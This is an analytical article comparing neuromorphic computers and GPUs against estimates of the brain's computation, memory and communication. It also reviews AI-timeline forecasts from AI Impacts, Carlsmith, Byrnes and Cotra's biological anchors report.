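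Largely because SpiNNaker2 uses separate memory chips, SpiNNcloud holds about 40 times as many synapses as Hala Point, so 19 SpiNNclouds would match a brain's synapse count. They would contain 660,000 chips and 100 million cores, ten times as many cores as the largest machine the company sells. They would draw between 1.3 and 3.3 megawatts in normal use, and up to 165 kilowatts even with every chip idle.

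TU Dresden gives SpiNNcloud's cost as 9 million euros, so 19 of them would cost about 170 million euros. Forecasters have used $1 million as the budget for an affordable project.

### Neuron counts and animal brains

Intel's announcement says Hala Point has about as many neurons as an owl's brain or a capuchin monkey's cortex, but that the machine is not intended for modelling brains. Zhejiang University's *World's first 2-billion-neuron brain-inspired computer unveiled by ZJU* (2025) describes Darwin Monkey's neuron count as approaching a macaque's. Live Science's *China's 'Darwin Monkey' is the world's largest brain-inspired supercomputer* goes further, describing the machine as "roughly on par with the neural structure of a macaque".

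A macaque has about 6 billion neurons, three times as many as Darwin Monkey. The difference in synapses is much greater. The macaque model by Golosio and colleagues used 24 billion synapses for 4.1 million neurons. At that density, Darwin Monkey's 100 billion synapses would be enough for 17 million neurons, less than 1% of its stated capacity of over 2 billion. Darwin Monkey could hold about four copies of the Tokyo team's model of a mouse's cortex, which had 26 billion synapses, and Hala Point could hold about five.

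Some claims get even the number of neurons wrong. Silicon Saxony's *SpiNNcloud Expands in Germany with Leipzig University AI and HPC System* (2025) announces a machine with about 650,000 cores and mentions simulating at least 10.5 billion neurons. At 1,000 neurons per core, the Leipzig machine can hold about 0.65 billion. The 10.5 billion figure matches the largest system in SpiNNcloud's range.

### Measurements against graphics processors

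Intel reports that Loihi-based systems can run AI models and solve optimisation problems using a hundredth of the energy of conventional processors, at up to 50 times the speed. These are best cases, and Intel's supporting papers mostly cover small tasks.

Intel says Hala Point can perform 20 quadrillion operations per second, with an efficiency of 15 trillion operations per second per watt. It measured the efficiency by feeding random noise to a network of 14,784 layers. Intel had removed 90% of the network's connections, and only about 10% of its neurons were active at a time. The stated speed is about 50 times the 380 trillion synapses the machine can process each second, so it presumably includes multiplications the machine could skip. The test shows that Hala Point can exploit inactivity very well, but not how many useful networks are that inactive.

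Test results on real tasks depend heavily on how the data arrive. *Accelerating Linear Recurrent Neural Networks for the Edge with Unstructured Sparsity* (2025) compared Loihi 2 with Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer with a graphics processor, at removing noise from speech. A new piece of sound arrived every 8 milliseconds. Loihi 2 used 1,128 microjoules (millionths of a joule) per piece, while the Jetson used 36,528, or 32 times as much. When the Jetson waited for ten pieces and processed them together, its energy use fell to 3,720 microjoules per piece, about three times Loihi 2's.

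Even that comparison favoured Loihi 2, because Loihi 2 used 8-bit weights while the Jetson used 32-bit numbers. The researchers acknowledged that a better Jetson program might narrow the gap. For a hearing aid, though, waiting 80 milliseconds for ten pieces would be a serious drawback, so the larger ratio would be the relevant one.

A test on recognising spoken digits shows why waiting helps so much. In *Eventprop training for efficient neuromorphic applications* (2025), the network was too small to fill the Jetson's graphics processor. Most of the time for one recording went on starting three small programs at every time step, at about 10 microseconds each. When many recordings were processed together, they shared these starts, which cut the energy per recording by a factor of up to 20, but each result took longer to arrive.

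Neuromorphic chips can also save energy while running more slowly. *Convolutional Sparse Coding via the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2* (2026) compared Loihi 2 with a graphics processor on a method that represents an image with as few stored patterns as possible. The graphics processor was always faster when the program applied the patterns at every position in the image, often by a large margin, but the gap shrank considerably when the program used every second position. Loihi 2 used substantially less energy in both cases, though the comparison counted only dynamic energy, which excludes what a chip consumes while idle.

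There is less evidence for language models. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (2025) adapted an existing language model to Loihi 2. The model has 370 million weights and works without matrix multiplication. The researchers ran one block of the model on one chip and estimated the performance of the rest. Zhejiang University reports that Darwin Monkey runs a "brain-inspired" version of the Chinese language model DeepSeek, but gives no measurements of speed or energy.

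Dense arithmetic and heavy memory traffic can each remove the advantage entirely. In dense arithmetic, nearly every number matters. SpiNNaker2 performs at most 2.7 trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt, about the same as Nvidia's H100, a data-centre graphics processor that benefits from a much newer manufacturing process. On memory traffic, *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives* (2024) points out that many published savings count arithmetic but overlook the movement of data. A spiking network often needs several time steps to express what an ordinary network expresses in a single number. If the chip has to read its memory again at every step, the extra reads can use as much energy as the simpler arithmetic saves.

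Large ratios also depend on which processor is used for comparison. *Chinese team's brain-mimicking chip 'up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU'* (Chik, 2026) reports on a Peking University chip that stores and processes data in the same memory array. The chip was compared with Nvidia's A100, a graphics processor from 2020, on modelling brain structures, a task that suits such a chip far better than a graphics processor.

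### Why there is no consumer version

Companies have begun selling small neuromorphic chips for sensors and other low-power devices, but the large machines are research equipment. Intel calls Hala Point a research prototype and gives outside researchers access to Loihi 2 through a membership scheme. SpiNNcloud does sell its systems. According to the European Innovation Council's *SpiNNcloud*, the company delivered its first hardware to a pilot customer in 2024 and had just over 50 employees in 2025. That November, SpiNNcloud (2025) announced a US research machine with 393 million neurons and ranked it among the four largest in the world.

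Like Thinking Machines, SpiNNcloud has few buyers to share the cost of designing a chip. TU Dresden's 9 million euros is about 260 euros per chip, including boards and racks. At that price, $1,000 would buy roughly four chips, which could hold about six millionths of a brain's synapses. Europe had also paid for much of the development through its billion-euro Human Brain Project.

Spiking networks are also hard to train. The usual training method calculates how a slight change in each weight would alter the network's error, then adjusts the weights to reduce it. But a spiking neuron either fires or does not, so a slight change in a weight usually has no effect on whether it fires, and occasionally has an abrupt effect. Researchers get round this by treating the neuron's response as smooth during training or, as in the Eventprop method, by calculating how the error depends on the exact times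 of the spikes. Developers often still need graphics processors, because they train the network on them before transferring it to the neuromorphic chip.

The software is immature too. Kudithipudi and colleagues report that neuromorphic chips differ so much that a program for one rarely runs on another, and that the programming tools require detailed knowledge of the hardware, whereas in mainstream AI a developer can describe a network in a few lines and leave the rest to standard software. They also report that most users will not switch without a clear advantage. Neuromorphic hardware has proved faster or more energy-efficient in practice on certain tasks, but suitable applications are still hard to find. Quantum computing attracted billions of dollars partly because of a mathematical proof that a quantum computer could factor large numbers efficiently. Neuromorphic computing has no equivalent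 proof for an important problem.

Hala Point's main user, Sandia National Laboratories, does not expect it to replace ordinary computers either. In the lab's *1.15 billion artificial neurons arrive at Sandia*, lead researcher Craig Vineyard suggests that neuromorphic systems could take over subsidiary tasks from a supercomputer and reduce its energy use. His group was still developing algorithms that could use a machine this large.

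### The case for larger systems

Kudithipudi and colleagues argue that neuromorphic computing could be close to a breakthrough like the one in 2012, when the image-recognition network AlexNet won the ImageNet contest. Neural networks, too, had limited success until suitable hardware became available. A neuromorphic breakthrough might likewise start on a system as small as AlexNet's two graphics cards and then justify building much larger ones.

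The review also argues that hardware affects which ideas researchers get to test, and borrows the term "hardware lottery" for this. Graphics processors suit dense, regular networks, so those are the easiest to improve, whether or not they are the best. Sparse networks, in which most connections are missing and most units are inactive, might improve faster as they grow, but nobody can find out without hardware that runs them efficiently. Large neuromorphic machines would also help neuroscientists simulate brains in real time.

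The review states that the features of neuromorphic chips "do not offer a magical solution" and that engineers could achieve the same gains without imitating biology. It uses "scale" to mean having the size, speed and energy efficiency to handle complex real-world tasks, and many small devices working together could qualify.

Designers of Loihi 2 and SpiNNaker2 and researchers at Sandia helped write the review, so they have a professional interest in larger machines. The comparison with AlexNet also leaves out two of AlexNet's advantages. Gamers had already paid for its hardware, and ImageNet provided a contest that anyone could understand. The review acknowledges that neuromorphic computing lacks agreed benchmarks and that some of its most promising uses, such as learning throughout a system's life, are hard to benchmark. James Aimone of Sandia, a co-author, has also told his own laboratory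 that he expects the advantage to be clearest "at realistic brain-like scales", which would make a breakthrough on two chips unlikely.

### Mishra's three barriers

In *The Dimensionality Gap*, Mishra (2026) makes the stronger claim that conventional hardware faces three barriers to AGI that larger clusters cannot overcome. The brain is a three-dimensional network in which each neuron connects to about 7,000 others. Conventional processors are flat and keep most of their memory elsewhere. Mishra calculates how much communication, memory bandwidth and energy this mismatch would require.

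The communication argument imagines cutting a network of *N* units in half and counting the wires that cross the cut. In a solid block the cut is a surface, so the number of wires can grow in proportion to *N*^(2/3). On a flat chip the cut is a line, and the number grows only as *N*^(1/2). Traffic that fits through the block is therefore too much for the chip by a factor of *N*^(1/6). Mishra multiplies this by the 7,000 connections of each neuron:

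*N*^(1/6) × 7,000 = 660 × 7,000 ≈ 4.6 million extra data movements

The sixth root of 86 billion is about 66, so the answer should be about 460,000. Mishra also presents the result both as a total for each time step and as a figure for each neuron, and the abstract uses a different formula, *N*^(2/3) × 7,000, which gives about 140 billion. A more basic objection is that Mishra counts a separate message for every connection. A router like SpiNNaker2's sends one packet along the part of a route that connections share, even on a flat chip. Large computers also aren't limited to two dimensions, because their cables run in all three.

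The second barrier is memory bandwidth. If every neuron fires once a second and each synapse needs 8 bytes of reading and writing:

86 billion × 1 × 7,000 × 8 bytes ≈ 4.8 petabytes per second

That is about 1,400 times the bandwidth of one H100. The multiplication is correct, although 7,000 connections per neuron implies 600 trillion synapses, six times the number Mishra uses elsewhere. But the comparison is with a single graphics processor. TU Dresden's Capella cluster, which cost 12 million euros, has 496 of them, and 1,400 would in theory have enough bandwidth. Mishra estimates that closing even a 140-fold gap would take 20 to 30 years, but that matters only if the whole brain has to run on one chip.

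Mishra makes a stronger argument about scattered memory access, which may reach only 1% to 10% of a chip's full bandwidth. That would raise the number of processors needed to between 14,000 and 140,000. AI companies already operate clusters of that size.

Mishra calculates the energy barrier by dividing an H100's 700 watts by 10^13 operations per second, and gets roughly 60 picojoules per operation, 300 times the brain's 0.2. TU Dresden's figures for Capella give each H100 a peak of about 2 × 10^15 operations per second, 200 times Mishra's number. At peak efficiency, the arithmetic for 10^14 synaptic events per second would take 35 watts, or 70 if half of the counted operations are multiplications by zero that the chip skips, compared with Mishra's 6 kilowatts.

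Memory would use far more energy than arithmetic. At the 640 picojoules per access that Mishra cites, 10^14 accesses per second would take 64 kilowatts. The abstract's figure of 6 megawatts is about a hundred times higher. Mishra attributes the difference to the design of the memory system but does not calculate it.

A simpler calculation does reach megawatts. Capella's H100s have 94 gigabytes of memory each, so storing 100 trillion synapses at one byte each would take about 1,100 of them, drawing 0.7 megawatts at full power. Recording arbitrary wiring needs 9 bytes per synapse, which would take 9,600 processors and 6.7 megawatts. The 2-megawatt estimate for Hala Point lies between these two figures. Holding a brain's synapses on either kind of hardware today therefore takes megawatts. LineShine, the supercomputer that ran CerebroSim, already draws 42 megawatts.

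Mishra proposes combining stacked layers of neuromorphic circuits with connections that use light. The first device would have a billion neurons and 10 trillion synapses and draw at most 500 watts. It would have 78 times as many synapses as Hala Point and use a fifth of the power. Mishra describes these numbers as targets, and nobody has built such a device.

All three barriers apply to a machine that emulates the brain's wiring, so they are barriers to AGI only if AGI has to work that way. Mishra does not argue that it does, and accepts that language models "may not need brain-like hardware" and that other routes to AGI fall outside the paper's analysis. A network with regular layers, such as AlexNet, avoids most of the scattered memory access that the calculations depend on.

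## 2015 to 2025: putting a price on the brain's computation and communication

In 2015, eleven years before Mishra's paper, AI Impacts used several published estimates of the brain's computing power, based on different methods, to work out what matching hardware would cost per hour.

### From $3 to $1 trillion an hour

AI Impacts had found that in 2015 one FLOP/s of capacity cost about 10^-13 dollars an hour. Grace multiplied this price by five estimates of the brain. Moravec's estimate was in instructions per second, and a conversion formula from the 2008 emulation roadmap turned his 10^14 instructions into 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s:

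3 × 10^13 × $10^-13 = $3 an hour

Grace also assumed that prices would keep falling tenfold every four years, and calculated when each machine would cost the same as a person paid $100 an hour.

| Estimate | FLOP/s | Cost per hour in 2015 | Year the cost reaches $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 3 × 10^13 | $3 | 2009 |
| Kurzweil | 10^16 | $1,000 | 2019 |
| Roadmap, spiking network | 10^18 | $100,000 | 2027 |
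| Roadmap, electrophysiology | 10^22 | $1 billion | 2043 |
| Roadmap, metabolome | 10^25 | $1 trillion | 2055 |

The highest price is about 300 billion times the lowest, but the dates are only 46 years apart because each tenfold difference in price moves the date by four years. Even so, Grace placed the arrival of human-level hardware "somewhere in a half-century long haze".

Grace thought AI might not arrive as soon as the hardware did. The brain might use methods so simple that someone would find them soon after getting a large enough computer, or so clever that no affordable amount of hardware could make up for not knowing them. Grace thought the truth probably lay between these extremes, which would make human-level AI more likely than usual around the time the hardware arrived. If that time passed uneventfully, researchers could rule out the first extreme.

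Much of the uncertainty comes from mixing two questions. Moravec and Kurzweil estimated the computing power needed to do the brain's work, while the three roadmap figures are for simulating its cells. For the first question alone, the range in 2015 was $3 to $1,000 an hour, and the dates were 2009 and 2019.

### Counting messages instead of operations

A month later AI Impacts published its estimate of the brain's communication in TEPS, the number of network links a machine follows per second. AI Impacts suspected that communication limits the brain more than computation does, since the brain spends so much energy and material on sending signals. Communication also limits large computers, because the number of connections they need grows faster than the number of processors. The estimate also served as a check on the earlier ones, which all measured computation.

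The calculation multiplies the number of synapses by the average firing rate:

Low: 1.8 × 10^14 synapses × 0.1 spikes per second = 18 trillion TEPS

High: 3.2 × 10^14 synapses × 2 spikes per second = 640 trillion TEPS

The supercomputer Sequoia held the record at the time, at 23.8 trillion traversed edges per second. By this measure, the best computer in the world was somewhere between slightly better than a brain and 27 times worse.

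AI Impacts put the price of communication at $0.26 an hour for each GTEPS (a billion TEPS). At that price, the brain's 18,000 to 640,000 GTEPS would cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour. Sequoia's price of roughly $250 million supports the estimate. Spread over three years, it comes to $9,500 an hour, or $0.40 an hour for each GTEPS.

At a tenfold fall every four years, the time needed to reach $100 an hour is

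Low: 4 × log₁₀(4,700 / 100) ≈ 6.7 years

High: 4 × log₁₀(170,000 / 100) ≈ 12.9 years

AI Impacts gave the range as seven to fourteen years, or 2022 to 2029. Grace (2015), in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, called the rate of price decline a "fairly wild guess" but concluded that human-level hardware would probably arrive soon, if it hadn't already.

The estimate rests on several other assumptions:

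- Only communication between neurons matters. Signals within a neuron count for nothing.
- Following a link does the same job as sending a spike. A spike's timing may carry extra information, but doubling the number of moments at which a neuron could fire adds only one bit per spike. One of the researchers expected the whole effect to be less than a factor of two.
- Synapses are active as often as the average neuron fires. This would be wrong if the busiest neurons had unusually many synapses, or unusually few.
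- It makes no difference if some links carry far more traffic than others.
- The benchmark's networks are similar enough to the brain's. They have up to 2.2 trillion points with 32 links each, while the brain has about 100 billion neurons with 3,600 to 6,400 links each, counting both incoming and outgoing ones.

AI Impacts defended the last assumption by pointing out that a group of ten connected points with ten links each is much like one point with about ninety links. The total number of links matters most, and AI Impacts expected the cost of following each link to rise with the logarithm of that total. By that rule, a network with three times as many links as the largest benchmark network would cost only about 3% more per link.

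### The forecast after ten years

In November 2025 a cluster of 8,192 H100 processors in Dallas reached 410 trillion TEPS, twice the previous record. According to NVIDIA, which made the processors and wrote the software, the cluster searched a network of 2.2 trillion points and 35 trillion links. The cluster belongs to CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, so any customer with enough money could have rented similar hardware.

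Each H100 handled about 50 billion TEPS, so matching the brain's 18 to 640 trillion TEPS would take between 360 and 12,800 H100s.

TU Dresden's Capella cluster cost 12 million euros for 496 H100s, or about 24,000 euros per processor, including its share of the servers and network. Spreading that cost over three years, as AI Impacts did with supercomputers, gives roughly $1 an hour per processor before electricity and staff. At that rate, matching the brain's communication cost about $360 to $12,800 an hour.

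| | 2015 estimate | Forecast for November 2025 | Cost at Capella's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per GTEPS-hour | $0.26 | $0.0006 | $0.02 |
| Brain, low end | $4,700 an hour | $11 an hour | $360 an hour |
| Brain, high end | $170,000 an hour | $400 an hour | $12,800 an hour |

At AI Impacts' rate, the price would have fallen 420-fold over ten and a half years. It actually fell about 13-fold, or tenfold every nine and a half years. The low end of the range should have dropped below $100 an hour in early 2022, but in late 2025 it was still more than three times that price. The gap between forecast and actual prices is larger for rented hardware, because rent also covers power, staff and the owner's profit. At $2 an hour per processor, the range would be $720 to $25,600 an hour.

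Much of the progress that did occur came from software. Graph500, which runs the benchmark, listed several large H100 machines in June 2025. Per processor, one in Barcelona reached about 3.5 GTEPS, NVIDIA's Eos about 12, and the Dallas cluster, then running on half as many processors, 31. If the best software had been no better than that on Eos, the price would have fallen only threefold since 2015.

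NVIDIA's Dallas software changed how the processors communicate. A simple search program moves pieces of the network being searched to whichever processor needs them, which clogs the connections between machines. Programmers avoid this by sending a small message that tells the processor already holding the data to do the work. Until recently, ordinary processors handled these messages with a few hundred threads at a time. NVIDIA's software lets hundreds of thousands of threads on the graphics processors send messages at once, bundles the messages, and passes them straight to the network hardware. CerebroSim, the 2026 whole-brain simulation, bundles its spikes for the same reason.

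The Dallas cluster still led the ranking in June 2026. *スパコンランキングの結果概要* (2026), a summary by Japan's science ministry (MEXT), puts LineShine second and Fugaku third. Fugaku scored 204 trillion TEPS in 2025. If that score and the Dallas cluster's 410 trillion have not changed, LineShine's score is between the two.

### What a TEPS score leaves out

LineShine's benchmark score is at least twice the brain's rate of roughly 10^14 synaptic events per second. But CerebroSim's run on most of LineShine took about 2,900 seconds. If it simulated one to ten seconds of brain activity, and each synapse was active about once a second, it processed events hundreds or thousands of times more slowly than in the benchmark.

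IBM's 2012 simulation on Sequoia, which ran 137 trillion synapses 1,542 times slower than real time, shows a similar gap. Even if the neurons fired 8.1 times per simulated second, as in IBM's smaller run that year, Sequoia processed only about 0.7 trillion events per second, a thirtieth of its record on the benchmark.

One reason is how often the processors have to wait for one another. At the record speed, searching all 35 trillion links takes about 85 milliseconds. The search spreads outwards in rounds, and it needs only a handful of rounds because any two points in such a network are only a few links apart. Each round can last many milliseconds and involve trillions of links. A brain simulation with one-millisecond steps needs 1,000 rounds for every second of activity, and it must finish each round within a millisecond to keep up with the brain.

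Search programs can also skip links. Once a program has reached most points, it is quicker to work backwards from the rest, because it can stop checking a point's links as soon as it finds one to a point already reached. The benchmark still counts all the links, including the skipped ones. Several entries in Graph500's list name this technique. A simulation can't use it, because every spike changes the neuron that receives it.

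AI Impacts had described the brain's TEPS as a lower bound on the communication needed to simulate a brain, and these runs suggest the true requirement is much higher. The benchmark could still be a fair guide for an AI that works differently from the brain, but nobody knows how many links such an AI would have to follow.

The size of the test network also matters. Graph500's *November 2025 Green* (2025) list ranks machines by speed per watt, and its leader for small networks is a single computer at Hunan University that reached 1,845 GTEPS on 83 watts. It matched the speed of 37 of the H100s in Dallas, and ten such computers would match the low end of the brain's range. But its network had only about a billion links, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the number in the brain. A workstation with a single RTX 6000 Ada graphics card reached 265 GTEPS, five times the speed of one of the Dallas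 H100s, on a network of just 134 million links.

Small networks are faster to traverse because they fit in memory close to the processor, and no message has to travel to another machine. One IBM computer with a Tesla P100 graphics processor is listed at 204 GTEPS on a network with a billion links but only 42 GTEPS on one with 17 billion links.

The difference in energy efficiency is greater still. The Hunan computer reached 22 GTEPS per watt. TSUBAME4.0, a Japanese cluster, reached 0.014 GTEPS per watt when searching a network of 34 billion links, and at that efficiency 10^14 TEPS would take 7 megawatts. The brain's 10^14 synaptic events per second on 20 watts are equivalent to 5,000 GTEPS per watt, over 200 times the Hunan computer's efficiency.

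### Carlsmith's four methods

In 2020 Carlsmith used four methods to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough to do what the brain does, given the right software.

The mechanistic method adds up the arithmetic needed to model the parts of the brain that matter for its behaviour. Carlsmith started from 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arriving at synapses each second and allowed 1 to 100 operations for each:

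Low: 10^13 × 1 = 10^13 FLOP/s

High: 10^15 × 100 = 10^17 FLOP/s

Calculating when each neuron fires adds 100 to 1 million operations per second per neuron, which for 10^11 neurons also comes to between 10^13 and 10^17. Learning involves many chemical processes, but most are slow, so a program could update them much less often. Carlsmith therefore did not expect them to change the total much.

The functional method, which Moravec used, estimates the computing needed to do the job of one part of the brain and scales up to the whole. Carlsmith considered the retina and the visual cortex, which researchers can compare with image classifiers. If a classifier needs 10^10 operations per picture, labels ten pictures a second and does the equivalent work of 1% of the brain, the whole brain needs 10^13 FLOP/s. But the visual cortex also judges distance, follows movement and guides the hands. If all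 this takes 1,000 times as much computing as naming objects, the estimate rises to 10^16 FLOP/s. Nobody has measured that factor, so the method gives only weak evidence.

The limit method uses physics to set a ceiling. Erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, called Landauer's limit, which at body temperature is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. A brain running on 20 watts can therefore erase at most

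20 / (3 × 10^-21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits per second

If each useful operation erases at least one bit, the brain performs at most about 10^22 operations per second. Carlsmith used this kind of reasoning to reach his figure of 10^21 FLOP/s, which he thought more than 90% likely to be enough. The limit on operations is not a strict limit on FLOP/s, because an operation in the brain need not correspond to exactly one floating-point operation. It also gives little indication of how far below the limit the brain works.

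The communication method is to estimate what computer could carry as much traffic as the brain, as AI Impacts had done with TEPS. Carlsmith discussed it only briefly and did not base his conclusion on it.

Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough. That is the middle of the mechanistic range on a logarithmic scale, and ten times Moravec's figure. He didn't go higher because much of the detail inside a cell may exist to keep the cell alive or to cope with noise, and a program could leave it out. A program also doesn't have to use the brain's method if another does the same job with less computation. The main reason for caution is that neuroscientists still disagree about how much computing goes on inside a single neuron, and Carlsmith regarded all his numbers as rough.

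One H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At Capella's price, Carlsmith's central figure therefore costs about $1 an hour. The cost of matching the brain's memory or communication with the same processor is very different:

| Measure | Brain | H100s needed | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, Carlsmith's central figure | 10^15 FLOP/s | 1 | $1 |
| Memory, one byte per synapse | 100 terabytes | 1,100 | $1,100 |
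| Memory, including arbitrary wiring | 900 terabytes | 9,600 | $9,600 |
| Communication, AI Impacts' range | 18 to 640 trillion TEPS | 360 to 12,800 | $360 to $12,800 |

Hardware that matches the brain's arithmetic alone already costs far less than a $100-an-hour worker, but hardware that matches its memory or communication costs more than the worker, and over 100 times more at the high end.

### Cannell on the limits of efficiency

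All these prices could fall a long way if engineers learned to build machines far more efficient than the brain. Jacob Cannell, an AI researcher, argued in *Brain efficiency* (2022) that they probably can't. He thought the brain was already close to the best that physics allows for a conventional computer of its size and power.

This seems at first to conflict with the brain's energy use. Twenty watts shared among 10^14 synaptic events per second is 0.2 picojoules per event, almost 70 million times Landauer's limit for erasing one bit. Cannell gave three reasons for the gap. First, Landauer's limit applies to an operation too slow and unreliable for any practical computer, and a reliable one takes dozens of times more energy. Second, a synapse scales an incoming signal by a strength that can take many values, which is more than flipping a bit, and it must move many charged particles to do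 this accurately. Third, most of the energy goes on carrying signals along fibres, and Cannell argued that the minimum energy needed to send a bit down a wire rises with the wire's length.

The last step drew the most criticism on LessWrong. Optical fibres and coaxial cables carry bits over long distances using much less energy per metre than Cannell's model seems to require. Critics concluded that the energy needed depends on the material and design of the wire, and that there is no such physical minimum. Cannell replied that these cables are far too thick to replace the brain's wiring, which packs an enormous number of fibres into a small space. His claim is therefore most plausible for a machine as small as a brain, since a data centre has room for thicker cables.

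Cannell also left out reversible computing, which avoids erasing information and so could in principle go below Landauer's limit. No one has yet built a practical, large-scale reversible computer.

If Cannell is right, a machine that handles 10^14 synaptic events per second will never need much less than 20 watts. That would hardly affect the price, because 20 watts of electricity costs less than a cent an hour. Today's hardware uses megawatts to hold and run a network of that size, so engineers could improve its efficiency by a factor of 100,000 before matching the brain's. The limit applies only to the energy used per event, and a better program might need fewer events.

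### Byrnes on AGI with a gaming computer

Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI at the Astera Institute, expected a better program to need much less hardware. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he imagined that researchers already knew how to build AGI and had spent a few years making it efficient. He gave a 75% chance that it could then run at human speed on a single high-end gaming computer of January 2023, and an 85% chance that a gaming computer on sale in 2033 could run it at a fifth of human speed or better. Both estimates are for running the system, not training it.

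The computer Byrnes had in mind contained an RTX 4090 graphics card, which performs about 8 × 10^13 operations per second on 32-bit numbers. This is close to Moravec's estimate and about a twelfth of Carlsmith's central figure. Byrnes thought that the mechanistic method overstates the computation needed by anyone who understands what the brain's circuits are doing. For example, simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator would take millions of operations for each sum, whereas a program that adds the two numbers directly needs one.

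The memory requirement is harder to meet. The RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes, or about 190 billion bits, which is roughly one bit for every 500 of the brain's 10^14 synapses. The rest of the computer has more memory, but the card can read it only slowly. Byrnes's estimate can therefore be right only if human-level thought needs almost none of the detail in the brain's synapses.

Much of the information stored in the brain's synapses may be redundant. The brain needs a separate set of synapses to detect edges in each part of the visual field, while a convolutional network like AlexNet reuses a single set of weights across the whole image. Neurons are also unreliable, so the brain may use many of them to hold what a computer could store once. But this redundancy is clearest in the early stages of vision, and nobody knows whether the synapses that store a person's knowledge of law or carpentry contain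 as much.

Cannell's view of the brain suggests the opposite. Synapses use a great deal of energy, so evolution would have favored brains with fewer of them if one bit could do the work of 500. The reply is that evolution could only improve the existing design. It could make synapses use less energy, but it could not produce a brain that stores one copy of a circuit and uses it everywhere, as a computer does.

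Byrnes's estimate is difficult to test because it depends on a program that nobody had written. Running AGI on a gaming computer would confirm the estimate and show that AGI never required brain-scale memory or communication, but a failed attempt would not refute the estimate, since the right program might still be missing.

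## 2020 to 2026: hardware limits and the timing of AGI

Byrnes, like Moravec and Kurzweil before him, estimated what it would take to run AGI once someone had built it. But a company has to train a model before it can run one, and training had become very expensive by 2020. OpenAI used a total of about 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP) to train its language model GPT-3. A machine working at 10^15 FLOP per second, Carlsmith's central figure for the brain, would take about three years to do that many. If AGI needed far more training than GPT-3, a lack of training hardware could delay it long after the hardware to run it had become cheap.

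### Cotra's method

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report for Open Philanthropy, asked when someone could afford to train a "transformative" model. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a summary by a research group that studies AI trends, gives Cotra's definition: many copies of the model, running together, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her main calculation has four parts:

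1. **Running.** Cotra started with 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain and multiplied it by ten, because the network designs of 2020 seemed cruder than the brain's. The model would need 10^16 FLOP for each "subjective second", the time in which it processes as much as a person does in one second.
2. **Size.** From the usual ratio of arithmetic to weights in neural networks, she estimated that such a model would have about 3 × 10^14 weights, similar to the number of synapses in a brain.
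3. **Examples.** Larger networks need more training examples. Cotra assumed that the number grows as the number of weights to the power of 0.8, which gives about 22 trillion examples.
4. **Horizon.** An example has to last long enough to show whether a change has made the model better or worse. For predicting the next word this takes about a second, but for learning to plan a project it could take months.

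Multiplying the first, third and fourth quantities gives the training requirement. With examples that last 32 subjective seconds:

10^16 × 2.2 × 10^13 × 32 ≈ 7 × 10^30 FLOP

If each example lasts a year, the requirement is a million times larger. Cotra called this horizon her biggest source of uncertainty, so she used three ranges for it. She also considered three other ways of estimating the requirement. The table gives Epoch AI's medians and the weights that follow from Cotra's text. The medians differ somewhat from the simple multiplication because Cotra used a range for every quantity.

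| Basis for the estimate | Median training requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Computing done by one brain from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, examples of seconds to minutes | 10^32 | 20% |
| Network with as many weights as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, examples of minutes to days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, examples of weeks to years | 10^37 | 15% |
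| Computing done by all nervous systems during evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

The other 10% covers the possibility that all six estimates are too low. Almost all the computation in the evolution estimate comes from tiny worms, with 10^21 animals each performing 10^4 FLOP/s for 10^16 seconds.

Cotra assumed that a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020. At that price, the 3 × 10^34 FLOP in the fourth row would have cost $300 quadrillion, so her dates depended on how quickly training would become affordable. She expected the price of computing to halve every two and a half years, and better algorithms to halve the amount needed every two to three years. She also expected the largest training budget to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP. From these assumptions, she calculated an 8% chance that a transformative model would be affordable by 2030,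 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

### How the forecast moved

The assumptions about prices, budgets and algorithms mattered more than the estimate of the brain's computing power. In 2022 the organisers of a forecasting tournament asked people with strong forecasting records to predict all three. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that using their median answers moved Cotra's forecast from 2050 to around 2090, with her training requirements unchanged.

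Cotra (2022) moved in the opposite direction in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, giving a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. She now thought that a model able to do most AI research would be enough, because it would speed up all later development. Such a model might learn mainly from short examples. She had also underestimated by a factor of nearly ten how much computing a dollar bought in 2020.

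Cotra's largest error was underestimating algorithmic progress. The blogger Scott Alexander compares her assumptions with data from 2020 to 2025 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). She came close on budgets and chip prices, although *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* had objected that her budget of $1 billion for 2025 was too high. For algorithms, she relied mainly on a study of how quickly researchers had reduced the computing needed to match AlexNet. She then assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because researchers could not optimise for it directly. Algorithmic efficiency at the frontier tripled each year, while she had expected it to rise by about 30%. With all three factors combined, effective training compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold.

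A rough calculation shows the effect. Going from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP to 3 × 10^34 requires a 300-billion-fold increase:

At 3.6-fold a year: log(3 × 10^11) / log(3.6) ≈ 21 years, or 2041

At 10.7-fold a year: log(3 × 10^11) / log(10.7) ≈ 11 years, or 2031

Cotra's own date was later than 2041 partly because she expected budgets to grow more slowly in later decades. An error in the brain estimate changes the date much less. If the brain performs ten times as many operations as she assumed, the network needs ten times the arithmetic per example and about six times as many examples. At the faster growth rate, the resulting 63-fold increase in training computation delays the date by less than two years. Alexander reports that when John Crox put the measured growth rates into a later version of the model, the resulting date was 2030.

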